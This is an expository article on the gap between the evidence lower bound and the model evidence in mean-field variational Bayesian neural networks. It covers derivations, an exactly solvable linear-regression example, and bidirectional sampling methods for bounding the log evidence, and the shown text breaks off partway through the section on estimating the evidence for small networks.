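# The gap between the evidence lower bound and model evidence in variational Bayesian neural networks

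## Bayesian neural networks, model evidence and the evidence lower bound

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, the adjustable numbers on its connections, instead of a single value for each. Ordinary training searches for one setting of the weights that fits the data well. Bayesian training gives every setting a probability based on how well it fits the data and how plausible it was beforehand, then forecasts by averaging over all settings according to those probabilities. This is useful because settings that give similar forecasts near the training data may give different ones far from it, and the spread of the forecasts can serve as a measure of what the network has not learned.

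Nobody can do this averaging exactly for a network of practical size. Variational inference replaces the exact distribution with a simpler one, which it fits by maximising the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. The ELBO never exceeds the log evidence, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to its training data. The gap is the difference between the two, and it determines how much of the Bayesian argument applies to the network trained this way.

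### Prior, likelihood, posterior and evidence

Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, treat a network as a probabilistic model. Given an input $x$ and weights $w$, the network's outputs are the parameters of a distribution $p(y \mid x, w)$ over possible answers: a list of class probabilities in classification, usually a Gaussian around the predicted value in regression. Multiplying over the $N$ training examples gives the likelihood,

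$$p(D \mid w) = \prod_{n=1}^{N} p(y_n \mid x_n, w),$$

which is the probability that a network with weights $w$ gives to the training outputs $D$, taking the inputs as known. Its negative logarithm is the familiar training loss, cross-entropy for classes and squared error (up to constants) for a Gaussian.

The prior $p(w)$ is a distribution over weights that the modeller fixes before seeing the data. A common choice is a Gaussian with mean zero and variance $s^2$ for each weight separately. Bayes' theorem combines prior and likelihood into the posterior, the distribution over weights once the data are in:

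$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\, p(w)}{p(D)}, \qquad p(D) = \int p(D \mid w)\, p(w)\, dw.$$

The denominator $p(D)$ is the evidence, also called the marginal likelihood. It is the average probability that networks with weights drawn from the prior assign to the training data. For continuous outputs these probabilities are densities, so the log evidence can be positive. A model can have one weight setting that fits the data perfectly and still have low evidence if nearly all the other settings fit badly. A very flexible model spreads its probability over many possible datasets, so it assigns little to the one that occurred. Harvey, Pleiss and Hughes (2026), in *Occam's Razor is Only as Sharp as Your ELBO*, therefore describe the evidence as a mathematical form of Occam's razor, which favours simple models as long as they explain the data.

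Forecasts come from the predictive distribution. For a new input $x_*$ it is

$$p(y_* \mid x_*, D) = \int p(y_* \mid x_*, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw,$$

the average of the forecasts of all possible networks, each counted according to its posterior probability.

Both integrals run over as many dimensions as the network has weights, and the network's nonlinearity prevents an analytical solution. One alternative is Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws a long sequence of weight settings whose distribution approaches the posterior. It is exact in the limit, but Parra-Aldana and Sosa (2025) note in *Variational Inference for Fully Bayesian Hierarchical Linear Models* that it can require a prohibitive amount of computation for large models and datasets. Variational inference replaces the integration with optimisation. It searches a set of tractable distributions, the approximating family, for the approximate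 posterior $q(w)$, which is the member closest to the true posterior.

### The identity behind the bound

"Closest" needs a measure, and the usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \int q(w) \log \frac{q(w)}{p(w)}\, dw.$$

The Kullback-Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$ is the average, over draws from $q$, of the logarithm of the ratio between the draw's density under $q$ and its density under $p$. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions coincide. It is also asymmetric. Because the average is over draws from $q$, the divergence is large when $q$ puts probability on weights that have almost none under the posterior, but much smaller when $q$ misses part of the posterior.

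The KL divergence from $q$ to the exact posterior looks impossible to compute, since the posterior contains the unknown evidence. The way out is an identity that holds for any $q$ whatever. Parra-Aldana and Sosa derive it in a few lines:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\log p(D) &= \int q(w) \log p(D)\, dw \\
&= \int q(w) \log \frac{p(D, w)}{p(w \mid D)}\, dw \\
&= \int q(w) \log \frac{p(D, w)}{q(w)}\, dw + \int q(w) \log \frac{q(w)}{p(w \mid D)}\, dw \\
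&= \mathrm{ELBO}(q) + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(w) \,\|\, p(w \mid D)\big).
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line is true because $\log p(D)$ does not depend on $w$ and $q$ integrates to one. The second uses Bayes' theorem, where $p(D, w) = p(D \mid w)\,p(w)$ is the joint probability of data and weights. The third multiplies and divides by $q(w)$ inside the logarithm and splits the result into two terms. The last term is the KL divergence from $q$ to the exact posterior, and it equals the gap between the log evidence and the ELBO. Since it cannot be negative, the ELBO cannot exceed the log evidence.

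The ELBO itself no longer contains the posterior. Writing the joint probability as likelihood times prior gives the form that people optimise:

$$\mathrm{ELBO}(q) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(D \mid w)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(w) \,\|\, p(w)\big).$$

The expected log-likelihood is high when networks drawn from $q$ fit the training data. The subtracted term, the KL divergence from $q$ to the prior, penalizes moving $q$ away from the prior. This term is computable. It is easy to confuse with the KL divergence from $q$ to the posterior, which is the gap between the ELBO and the log evidence and is not computable.

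The size of the gap between the ELBO and the log evidence does not identify the kind of error in the approximation. Suppose a model has a single weight with two possible values, equally probable under the prior, and the data have probability 0.8 under the first value and 0.2 under the second. The evidence is 0.5, its logarithm is −0.693, and the posterior probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. If $q$ equals the prior, the expected log-likelihood is −0.916 and the KL to the prior is zero, so the ELBO is −0.916 and the gap is 0.223 nats. If $q$ instead puts all its probability on the first value, the expected log-likelihood rises to −0.223 and the KL to the prior rises to 0.693, so the ELBO and the gap are unchanged. The first $q$ does not use the data at all, while the second gives zero probability to a value whose posterior probability is 0.2.

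### One training step

The most common approximating family for neural networks is the mean-field family, in which all weights are independent under $q$. In the Gaussian version, each weight $w_j$ has its own mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$, so the network has twice as many trainable parameters as an ordinary one. To keep $\sigma_j$ positive, Blundell and colleagues train an unconstrained parameter $\rho_j$ and set $\sigma_j = \log(1 + e^{\rho_j})$.

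The expected log-likelihood is an average over random weights, and training needs its gradient with respect to $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$. Reparameterisation provides this gradient by computing each weight from noise that does not depend on the parameters, using a fixed formula that can be differentiated with respect to both. With the training data split into $M$ equal minibatches and a Gaussian prior of mean zero and variance $s^2$, one training step runs as follows.

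1. Draw $\varepsilon_j$ from a standard Gaussian for every weight and set $w_j = \mu_j + \sigma_j \varepsilon_j$.
2. Run minibatch $D_i$ through the network with these weights and compute $-\log p(D_i \mid w)$, the ordinary loss summed over the minibatch.
3. Add $1/M$ of the KL divergence to the prior, which for two Gaussians has a closed form:
$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_j \left[ \log \frac{s}{\sigma_j} + \frac{\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - s^2}{2 s^2} \right].$$
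4. Backpropagate the ordinary loss to get its derivative $g_j$ for each sampled weight. The gradient for the mean is $g_j + \mu_j / (M s^2)$. The gradient for the standard deviation is $g_j \varepsilon_j + (\sigma_j / s^2 - 1/\sigma_j)/M$.
5. Multiply the second gradient by $1/(1 + e^{-\rho_j})$ to convert it into a gradient for $\rho_j$, and move $\mu_j$ and $\rho_j$ a small distance against their gradients.

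The factor $1/M$ splits the KL term, which belongs to the dataset as a whole, equally among the $M$ minibatches, so the minibatch losses over one pass sum to the negative ELBO. Blundell and colleagues also tried giving more of the KL term to the early minibatches of each pass, which leaves the sum of its weights unchanged. But multiplying the whole KL term by a constant other than 1 replaces the ELBO with a reweighted objective.

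Averaged over the noise, $g_j \varepsilon_j$ equals $\sigma_j$ times the curvature of the loss in weight $j$. Setting the gradient for the standard deviation to zero over a full pass gives $1/\sigma_j^2 = 1/s^2 + h_j$, where $h_j$ is the average curvature for the whole dataset. A weight's distribution therefore becomes narrow if the fit depends sharply on that weight, and stays about as wide as the prior if the weight hardly matters and $h_j$ is near zero. Narrowing the distribution below the prior's width increases the KL term. With $s = 1$, a weight with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1 adds about 1.93 nats, and a hundred thousand such weights add about 193,000 nats, which a better fit to the data has to offset.

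After training, the network makes predictions by averaging the outputs from several sets of weights drawn from $q$. Training can be difficult because the loss fluctuates with every draw. Valdenegro-Toro (2026) warns in his lecture notes, *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, that the standard method needs several times more passes through the data than ordinary training and that the loss can diverge in large models. The gap in a real network may therefore have two parts, one that would remain even with the best member of the variational family and one that a better optimiser would remove.

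### Origins

This recipe took 22 years to reach its present form. *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (Hinton and van Camp, 1993) derived the same objective from data compression. In its setup, a sender transmits a network's weights and then its errors on the training cases, so that a receiver who has the inputs can reconstruct the outputs. A noisy weight takes few bits to send, because the receiver can recover the random bits that the sender used to pick its exact value. After subtracting these recovered bits ("bits back"), the message length for the weights is the KL divergence from $q$ to the prior. The total message length is the negative ELBO.

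Their one experiment predicted the effectiveness of peptide molecules from 128 measurements, with 105 training cases and a network of 521 weights. The trained network's squared error was 0.286 times the error from always guessing the mean, against 0.967 for the same network without noise or penalty. To get this result, they had to multiply the weight penalty by a coefficient that rose gradually from 0.05 to 1. With the full penalty from the start, the optimiser quickly settled on weights that carried almost no information, and the network predicted the mean for every molecule, an early case of reversion to the prior. This solution had the lowest value of the full objective among all those they found, which they called "a serious embarrassment" for the principle or for their way of applying it. They also left open how much is lost by using a $q$ without correlations between weights.

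The method then saw little use. In *Practical Variational Inference for Neural Networks* (2011), Graves attributed this to earlier authors' attempts to solve the integrals analytically, which is feasible only for the simplest architectures. He instead estimated the integrals by sampling weights from $q$. On a standard speech corpus, a recurrent network with 139,536 weights reached a phoneme error rate of 23.8%, compared with 27.1% for ordinary maximum likelihood. Graves's gradients for the variances relied on an approximation. Blundell and colleagues used reparameterisation to make the gradients unbiased, allowed priors other than Gaussians, and named the result Bayes by Backprop. On the MNIST handwritten digits, it performed about as well as dropout, a regularisation method that randomly switches off units during training.

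### Three uses of the ELBO

Researchers use the ELBO for three purposes, and the gap matters differently for each. To see why, it helps to write the hyperparameters $\eta$, such as the prior variance or the noise variance, into the identity:

$$\mathrm{ELBO}(q, \eta) = \log p(D \mid \eta) - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(w) \,\|\, p(w \mid D, \eta)\big).$$

The basic use of the ELBO is to fit $q$ with $\eta$ fixed. The log evidence is then constant, so raising the ELBO by one nat reduces the KL divergence from $q$ to the posterior by exactly one nat. A second use is to choose the hyperparameters by maximising the ELBO over both $q$ and $\eta$, in the hope that the same $\eta$ maximises the evidence. Harvey and colleagues list applications of this kind in mixture models, Gaussian processes and deep networks. Researchers also report the ELBO as an estimate of the log evidence.

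If the gap were 1,000 nats for every candidate $q$ and every value of $\eta$ under comparison, the reported log evidence would be 1,000 nats too low. The choice of hyperparameters would still be exactly right, because subtracting a constant from a curve does not move its peak. The ranking of one $q$ against another would not change either. The negative ELBO would also remain a valid message length in Hinton and van Camp's scheme, however loose it is as an estimate of the evidence.

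In practice, the gap varies with $\eta$. The evidence has zero slope at its peak, so the slope of the ELBO there is the slope of the gap with its sign reversed. Unless the gap also has zero slope at that point, the ELBO peaks elsewhere, on the side where the bound is tighter. Turner, Berkes and Sahani conclude in *Two problems with variational expectation maximisation for time-series models* that, for learning parameters, how evenly tight a bound is matters more than how tight it is. They demonstrate this in a small model with hidden variables where the exact likelihood is available. A mean-field $q$ gave the loosest of the three bounds they compared, yet it could give the best estimate of the noise variance, because one of the richer approximations overestimated the variance and the other underestimated it. The problem disappears if the family contains the exact posterior. In Bayesian linear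 regression, as Harvey and colleagues point out, a Gaussian $q$ with unrestricted covariance closes the gap at each update and leads to the same hyperparameters as the evidence.

Maximising the ELBO can also favour a poor $q$ when the model is fixed, because the restrictions on the family lower the ELBO more for some $q$ than for others. Exchanging two hidden units of a network, along with their connections, leaves its function unchanged, so the posterior has many equivalent peaks that a single mean-field Gaussian cannot cover. Kurle, Herbrich and colleagues (2022), in *On the detrimental effect of invariances in the likelihood for variational inference*, compare such a Gaussian with a mixture that covers the equivalent settings. Under their conditions, both give the same predictions, but the mean-field ELBO is lower. The difference shrinks to zero as $q$ approaches the prior, so maximising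 the mean-field ELBO favours a $q$ that has learned little from the data.

Most users want good forecasts from a network, and none of these uses guarantees them. Procházka (2026) notes in *Beliefs Beyond Posteriors* that the ELBO targets the evidence and the posterior rather than the predictive score. Under misspecification, when no setting of the weights reproduces the process that generated the data, even the exact posterior may not give the best forecasts the model could make.

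## The size of the gap in a linear model that can be solved exactly

In Bayesian linear regression, the posterior, the evidence and the best mean-field Gaussian all have closed forms, so the gap can be calculated exactly. This model is a neural network with no hidden layer, or the last layer of a deeper network whose other weights are fixed.

### The best diagonal Gaussian and its gap

The model predicts an output as $y = w^\top x$ plus Gaussian noise of variance $v$, where $x$ holds $P$ input values and $w$ holds $P$ weights with prior $\mathcal{N}(0, I)$. Let the $N$ training inputs be the rows of a matrix $X$, and collect the training outputs in a vector $y$. In this notation, the closed forms that Harvey and colleagues use are

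$$p(w \mid D) = \mathcal{N}(m, L^{-1}), \qquad L = I + \tfrac{1}{v} X^\top X, \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{v} L^{-1} X^\top y,$$

$$p(D) = \mathcal{N}(y \mid 0,\; X X^\top + v I).$$

The matrix $L$ is the posterior precision, the inverse of the posterior covariance. If all the other weights are known, the posterior variance of weight $j$ is $1/L_{jj}$. If they are unknown, its variance is the $j$-th diagonal entry of $L^{-1}$, which is at least as large.

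Now take a mean-field Gaussian $q$ with means $\mu_j$ and variances $\sigma_j^2$. The KL divergence from $q$ to the posterior is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big[(\mu - m)^\top L\, (\mu - m) + \sum_j L_{jj}\sigma_j^2 - \sum_j \log \sigma_j^2 - \log\det L - P\Big].$$

The means appear only in the first term, which is zero when $\mu = m$ and positive otherwise, so the best $q$ has exactly the right mean. Each variance appears only in $L_{jj}\sigma_j^2 - \log\sigma_j^2$, which is smallest at $\sigma_j^2 = 1/L_{jj}$. Margossian and Saul (2023), in *The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off*, start their analysis from this solution. The best $q$ therefore gives each weight the variance it would have if the others were known, although they are not. With these values the second term equals $P$ and cancels the last, which leaves

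$$\text{gap} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\sum_j \log L_{jj} - \log \det L\Big).$$

The gap is zero only if $L$ is diagonal, which requires the columns of $X$ to be orthogonal. The formula does not include the training outputs, so one can calculate the gap before seeing them. Margossian and Saul also show that the gap equals the entropy of the posterior minus the entropy of $q$. The best diagonal Gaussian is therefore more concentrated overall than the posterior whenever the two differ, but this does not show where it is too narrow or whether it is too wide anywhere.

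### An example with one direction of data

Suppose there are 10 observations with noise variance 1, and every input is the same vector, $(1, \dots, 1)/\sqrt{P}$. The fitted function at this input, $f = w^\top x$, is the sum of the weights divided by $\sqrt{P}$. Its prior variance is 1 for every $P$, so adding weights does not change the model's distribution over the observations, and the evidence is the same for every $P$.

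Here $L$ is the identity plus a matrix with $10/P$ in every position. Its diagonal entries are all $1 + 10/P$ and its determinant is 11, so

$$\text{gap} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(P \log\big(1 + \tfrac{10}{P}\big) - \log 11\Big).$$

The exact posterior variance of $f$ is $1/11$. Under $q$, each weight has variance $P/(P+10)$, and so does $f$.

| Weights $P$ | Gap (nats) | Exact variance of one weight | Exact variance of $f$ | Mean-field variance of either |
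|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.545 | 0.091 | 0.167 |
| 10 | 2.27 | 0.909 | 0.091 | 0.500 |
| 100 | 3.57 | 0.991 | 0.091 | 0.909 |
| 1,000 | 3.78 | 0.999 | 0.091 | 0.990 |

As $P$ grows, the gap approaches $(10 - \log 11)/2$, or 3.80 nats, and the mean-field variance of $f$ approaches the prior variance. With 1,000 weights, the ten observations reduce the variance of $f$ by 91% under the exact posterior and by 1% under $q$. The gap can therefore be less than 4 nats even when $q$ barely reduces the uncertainty in $f$. The fitted value is still correct, because $q$ has the same mean as the exact posterior.

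Suppose the ten outputs average 1 and their squared deviations from that average sum to 9. The log evidence is then −15.34 for every $P$, while the best mean-field ELBO is −15.94 with 2 weights and −19.12 with 1,000. Comparing the two models by ELBO would therefore favor the smaller one by 3.2 nats, even though both assign the same probability to the data.

Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, study nearly the same case, with all inputs along $(1, \dots, 1)$. At an input like the training inputs, the mean-field prediction is close to the exact one with 2 weights, but nearly indistinguishable from the prior's with 1,024. They prove that, in general, mean-field regression with a spherical prior overestimates the variance of $f$ on average over the training inputs. They also show that sharpening the whole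 posterior can correct the error in this example.

### Which correlations the diagonal family drops

The data in the example constrain only the sum of the weights. If one weight is higher than expected, the others must be lower in total, so every pair of weights has a negative posterior correlation of $-10/(11P - 10)$. This is −0.83 with 2 weights, −0.1 with 10 and −0.0009 with 1,000. In the largest model, any two weights are nearly independent, and each weight's variance under $q$ is within 1% of its exact posterior variance. But the model has 499,500 pairs of weights, and their small covariances add up. In the exact variance of $f$, the weights' own variances contribute 0.999 and the covariances subtract 0.908, leaving 0.091. The mean-field family sets all the covariances to zero, so it loses nearly all of the reduction in the variance of $f$ that the data provide.

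A diagonal Gaussian could still give $f$ the right variance by narrowing every weight's variance to 0.091. The objective heavily penalises this. Only one direction in weight space has a posterior variance of 0.091, and in the other 999 directions the variance is still 1, because no observation bears on them. When $q$ has the same variance in all directions, the KL divergence is a sum of one term per direction,

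$$\tfrac{1}{2}(r - 1 - \log r),$$

where $r$ is the ratio of $q$'s variance to the exact variance in that direction. Making $q$ eleven times too narrow in 999 directions costs 744 nats. Leaving it eleven times too wide in one direction costs 3.80. The optimum lies very close to the second choice: fitting all 1,000 variances raises the ELBO by only 0.025 nats over a $q$ that has the right mean and keeps every variance at its prior value.

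The terms of the same sum give each direction's contribution to the gap. With 2 weights, 0.48 of the 0.59 nats come from the difference between the weights, which the data do not constrain and for which $q$ is much too narrow. This error does not affect predictions at the training input. With 1,000 weights, 3.75 of the 3.78 nats come from the direction that determines $f$.

The correlations that a mean-field $q$ drops depend on the coordinates used for the weights, so the gap does too. If one axis of the weight space pointed along $(1, \dots, 1)$, the posterior would have no correlations and the gap would be zero, with the same prior, data and predictions. *Rotated Mean-Field Variational Inference and Iterative Gaussianization* (Chen and Liu, 2025) uses this fact in a method that looks for informative axes before fitting a mean-field $q$, using the eigenvectors of a matrix computed from the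 gradient of the log posterior. In the example that matrix is $I - L$, and its only eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue is $(1, \dots, 1)$, so the method would find the right axis at once.

### How small is small

*Convergence of Sparse Variational Inference in Gaussian Processes Regression* (Burt, Rasmussen and van der Wilk, 2020) shows how small the gap must be to guarantee an accurate variance in regression models with Gaussian posteriors. The KL divergence between two distributions over a whole function is at least as large as the divergence between their predictions at any single input. If the gap is at most $\gamma/2$, with $\gamma \le 1/5$, the relative error in the variance of $f$ at any input is less than $\sqrt{3\gamma}$. Guaranteeing an error below 10% this way requires a gap of at most about 0.0017 nats. The actual error may be much smaller than the bound, but a gap of 3.78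 nats is far too large for the bound to apply.

Even this link fails when the posterior is not Gaussian. In *Validated Variational Inference via Practical Posterior Error Bounds*, Huggins, Kasprzak and colleagues (2019) construct heavy-tailed posteriors for which a standard Gaussian $q$ has a KL divergence below 0.12 nats, although the posterior variance exceeds that of $q$ by an arbitrarily large factor.

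A gap of a few nats can also hide the opposite error. Margossian and Saul consider a posterior in which every pair of weights has the same positive correlation. With 1,000 weights and a correlation of 0.5, the gap formula gives 2.95 nats, but $q$ assigns each weight half its true variance. This posterior has one very wide direction and 999 narrower ones, and $q$ matches the variance along the narrower ones. As the number of weights grows, the gap per weight approaches zero, but $q$ still underestimates the variances by the same factor.

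Researchers often judge the mean-field approximation by this gap per weight. Mukherjee and Sen (2021), in *Variational Inference in high-dimensional linear regression*, prove that it goes to zero for priors confined to a bounded interval, under conditions on $X^\top X$. The main condition is that the sum of the squared off-diagonal entries grows more slowly than $P$. In the ten-observation example, this sum stays below 100 as $P$ grows. The theorem does not apply directly because the Gaussian prior there is unbounded, but the closed form shows that the gap per weight also goes to zero, and it is 0.0038 nats when $P$ is 1,000. The approximation is excellent by this standard, which is reasonable for estimating the log evidence to leading order but poor for estimating the variance of $f$.

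The total gap can be much larger than the limit of 3.80 nats in the example, which has little data. With 1,000 observations and 1,000 weights, it would be 343 nats, and the mean-field variance of $f$ would be 0.5 against an exact value of 0.001. The gap also depends on the scale of the inputs. If every input were $(1, \dots, 1)$ without the division by $\sqrt{P}$, the gap with ten observations and 1,000 weights would be 1,194 nats. The prior variance of $f$ would be 1,000, the mean-field variance 91 and the exact variance 0.1. The return to the prior variance that Odgers and colleagues describe therefore depends on the length of the inputs staying fixed as $P$ grows.

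Inputs that vary in many directions also produce large gaps. *Sub-optimality of the Naive Mean Field approximation for proportional high-dimensional Linear Regression* (Qiu, 2023) analyses random Gaussian inputs when the number of observations grows in proportion to the number of weights. In its worked cases, the prior sets some weights to exactly zero and draws the rest from a Gaussian. Numerical solutions of Qiu's equations show a gap per weight that does not vanish, so the total gap grows with $P$. For the Gaussian prior used here, the closed form gives a gap of about 0.056 nats per weight, or about 56 nats for 1,000 weights, when there are as many observations as weights, the noise variance is 1 and the columns of $X$ have length about 1.

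### Full covariance, and why it is not enough for a network

When the prior and the noise are Gaussian, as in the ten-observation example, a Gaussian $q$ with unrestricted covariance closes the gap because the posterior is also Gaussian. Such a $q$ can also work well when the posterior is only approximately Gaussian. Huggins and colleagues fitted a regression with two coefficients, 25 observations, strongly correlated inputs and noise with slightly heavier tails than a Gaussian. Their mean-field and full-covariance approximations both had nearly the right mean, but the error in the posterior standard deviations was 0.73 for mean-field and below 0.01 for full covariance.

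The obstacle in large models is partly the size of the full covariance matrix, which has $P(P+1)/2$ separate entries for $P$ weights. A model with 1,000 weights needs 500,500 entries, and the speech network that Graves trained in 2011, with 139,536 weights, would need 9.7 billion.

A full-covariance Gaussian would leave a gap in a neural network even with unlimited memory. In the linear model, the posterior is Gaussian because the log prior is quadratic in the weights and the output is linear in them, which makes the log-likelihood quadratic. A hidden layer multiplies weights together, so the output is no longer linear in them. In the smallest case, $f = w_1 w_2 x$, the data constrain the product $w_1 w_2$, and the posterior follows two curved ridges on which that product is nearly constant. A Gaussian has elliptical contours, so it cannot follow either ridge, whatever its covariance.

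A network's posterior also has many equivalent peaks because hidden units can be exchanged, one of the invariances that Kurle and colleagues analyse. When Margossian and Saul fitted a diagonal Gaussian to a mixture of well-separated peaks, it collapsed onto one of them. If a posterior consists of $K$ equally probable, well-separated copies of one peak and $q$ matches a single copy perfectly, the gap is $\log K$. A layer of 50 hidden units has $50!$ orderings, so this alone can add 148 nats to the gap. This contribution does not harm the forecasts, because all the copies represent the same function. In the regression with 1,000 weights, by contrast, a gap of 3.78 nats came with the loss of nearly all the reduction in uncertainty.

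## Measuring the gap in neural networks

For a trained network, the ELBO is easy to estimate by sampling weights from $q$, but the log evidence and the gap are not. In principle, averaging the likelihood over networks drawn from the prior would give the evidence. In practice, almost all of these networks fit the data badly, and a feasible number of draws will miss the rare ones that account for nearly all of the average. *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (2025) notes that there is no straightforward way even to approximate the log evidence or the gap separately.

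Estimating the evidence is hard even with good samples from the posterior, a difficulty that *Large Language Bayes* (2025) describes as famous. The average of $1/p(D \mid w)$ over the posterior is exactly $1/p(D)$, so the harmonic mean of the sampled likelihoods can serve as a simple estimator of the evidence. But that average depends heavily on rare samples with very low likelihood, which a finite run almost never contains. *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo* (Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams, 2015) tested the estimator on a clustering model, where it vastly overestimated the evidence.

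The alternative is to bound the log evidence from both sides. If another lower bound is 100 nats above the ELBO, the gap is at least 100 nats. Subtracting the ELBO from an upper bound on the log evidence gives an upper bound on the gap. In classification, zero is always an upper bound on the log evidence because the probability of a set of labels cannot exceed 1, so the gap is at most the negative ELBO.

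### Importance-weighted bounds

Lower bounds better than the ELBO can reuse the trained $q$. For a draw $w$ from $q$, define the ratio

$$R(w) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\, p(w)}{q(w)}.$$

Its average under $q$ is exactly the evidence, while the average of its logarithm is the ELBO. The gap comes from taking the logarithm before averaging, so averaging several ratios first should reduce it. The importance-weighted bound does this with $K$ independent draws:

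$$\mathrm{ELBO}_K = \mathbb{E}_{w_1, \dots, w_K \sim q}\left[\log \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} R(w_k)\right].$$

With $K = 1$ this is the ordinary ELBO, and increasing $K$ never lowers the bound. The mean of $K+1$ ratios equals the average of the $K+1$ means obtained by leaving out one ratio at a time. Because the logarithm is concave, the logarithm of that average is at least the average of the logarithms of those means, each of which has expectation $\mathrm{ELBO}_K$. Struski, Mazur and colleagues (2022) prove in *Bounding Evidence and Estimating Log-Likelihood in VAE* that the bound converges to the log evidence as $K$ grows if the ratios stay within a fixed positive range. Their experiments use image generators, where each draw is a short hidden code for one image rather than a full set of network weights.

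The number of draws needed depends heavily on the number of dimensions. In the regression with ten observations and 1,000 weights, nearly the whole gap of 3.78 nats came from one direction in which $q$ was about eleven times too wide. The variance of $R$ there is about 1.5 times its squared mean, so 150 draws give the evidence to within about 10%, or 0.1 nats. But this ratio grows exponentially with the number of such directions, if they are independent. With a hundred of them, it would be about $10^{38}$, and the same accuracy would take about $10^{40}$ draws.

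A $q$ that is too narrow causes a different problem, because it rarely samples regions where the ratio is very large. *Scalable Variable Selection and Model Averaging for Latent Regression Models* (2025) warns that variational approximations tend to have less variance than the posterior, which can make the ratios unstable. For a Gaussian posterior and a Gaussian $q$ in one dimension, the variance of $R$ is infinite if the posterior variance is at least twice that of $q$. This happens in the regression with two weights, where $q$ is six times too narrow along the difference between the weights.

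When the gap is large, averaging over more samples may close only a small part of it. Suppose that $\log R$ is Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$. Struski and colleagues' formulas for this case imply that the gap is $\sigma^2/2$, so a gap of 1,000 nats means a standard deviation of about 45 nats. The largest of a million draws lies about 4.9 standard deviations, or 217 nats, above the mean and dominates the sum. Averaging divides the sum by a million, which subtracts 13.8 nats from its logarithm. A million passes through the full dataset would therefore raise the bound by about 200 nats and leave a gap of about 800 nats.

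Struski and colleagues show that the same ratios also give an upper bound on the log evidence, $\mathbb{E}[\log R] + \log \mathbb{E}[R'/R]$, where $R'$ comes from a second, independent draw. In the Gaussian case above, the log evidence lies exactly halfway between this bound and the ELBO. If $q$ is too wide, the upper bound can be infinite, as happens with single draws in the regression with 1,000 weights. Averaging several ratios can make the bound finite, but a network with a large gap would again need an impractical number of draws.

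### Annealed importance sampling in both directions

Importance sampling fails when it has to get from one distribution to a very different one in a single step. Annealed importance sampling instead takes many small steps through a series of distributions proportional to $p(w)\,p(D \mid w)^{\beta}$, with $\beta$ rising from 0 (the prior) to 1 (the posterior).

1. Draw $w$ from the prior and start a running product at 1.
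2. Raise $\beta$ slightly, from $\beta_{t-1}$ to $\beta_t$, and multiply the product by $p(D \mid w)^{\beta_t - \beta_{t-1}}$.
3. Move $w$ with a Markov chain step that leaves the distribution for $\beta_t$ unchanged.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until $\beta$ reaches 1. The final product is an estimate of the evidence.

The expected value of the product equals $p(D)$, even if the Markov chain explores poorly. Since the product is never negative, it is rarely much larger than its expected value. The probability that its logarithm exceeds the log evidence by more than $b$ nats is below $e^{-b}$, or 0.7% for 5 nats. The logarithm is also below the log evidence on average. Grosse and colleagues therefore call it a stochastic lower bound. It converges to the log evidence as the steps in $\beta$ become smaller.

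Running the chain backwards gives an upper bound. The reverse chain starts from an exact posterior sample at $\beta = 1$ and returns to the prior, dividing by the likelihood factors instead of multiplying by them. The expected value of this product is $1/p(D)$, so minus its logarithm is a stochastic upper bound on $\log p(D)$. Using finer steps in both directions narrows the interval between the bounds. Once the bounds agree to within 1 nat, an error of more than a few nats is very unlikely.

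The upper bound requires an exact posterior sample, which is hard to obtain. Computing a lower bound only requires finding weights with high posterior probability, but computing an upper bound requires ruling out more of them elsewhere. If the starting sample comes from a chain that missed a major peak of the posterior, the supposed upper bound can lie below the true value. With artificial data, one can get an exact sample by drawing weights from the prior and then generating outputs from the network with those weights. The pair has the same joint distribution as if the outputs had been drawn first and the weights then drawn from the posterior, so the generating weights are an exact posterior sample for those outputs. Grosse and colleagues knew of no accurate upper bound for real data. To use their method on a Bayesian neural network, one would train $q$ on artificial labels and hope that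 the gap is similar for real ones.

The method was tested on three small models that are not neural networks, each with 50 data points in 25 dimensions. In the clustering model, mean-field variational inference took 0.1 seconds per run, but its best bound was still 15 nats below the log evidence after a correction for the $10!$ equivalent ways to number the clusters, which itself added 15 nats to the bound. Starting the optimiser from the parameters that had generated the data did not improve the bound, so the remaining gap came from the restricted variational family. An error of this size matters for choosing between models, because on data from the clustering model, the evidence favoured that model over the two alternatives by only 5.7 and 13.1 nats.

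### Estimates for small networks

Nested sampling starts with a set of weight settings drawn from the prior. At each step it removes the setting with the lowest likelihood and replaces it with a new draw from the part of the prior where the likelihood is higher. With $K$ settings, each step multiplies the remaining share of the prior by about $K/(K+1)$. Multiplying each slice of the prior by its likelihood and summing gives the evidence. In practice the new draws come from a Markov chain and are only approximate. In tests by Grosse and colleagues, nested sampling overestimated the evidence too often to count as a stochastic lower bound.

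In *Compromise-free Bayesian neural networks* (2020), Javid, Handley and colleagues applied nested sampling to regression networks with up to 156 parameters. They trained on 253 records of Boston house prices, with 13 inputs each, and compared 49 combinations of architecture, activation function and prior. The longest runs took up to 12 hours. An example posterior for a 45-dimensional model had several peaks and curved correlations, which no diagonal Gaussian can match. They did not report an ELBO for the same models, so the study does not give the gap.

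Thermodynamic integration uses the same series of distributions as annealing. Differentiating $\log \int p(w)\,p(D \mid w)^\beta\, dw$ with respect to $\beta$ gives the average log-likelihood at that $\beta$. The integral is 1 at $\beta = 0$ and equals the evidence at $\beta = 1$, which leads to the formula in *Mitigating mode collapse in normalizing flows by annealing with an adaptive schedule* (2025):

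$$\log p(D) = \int_0^1 \mathbb{E}_{\beta}\big[\log p(D \mid w)\big]\, d\beta.$$

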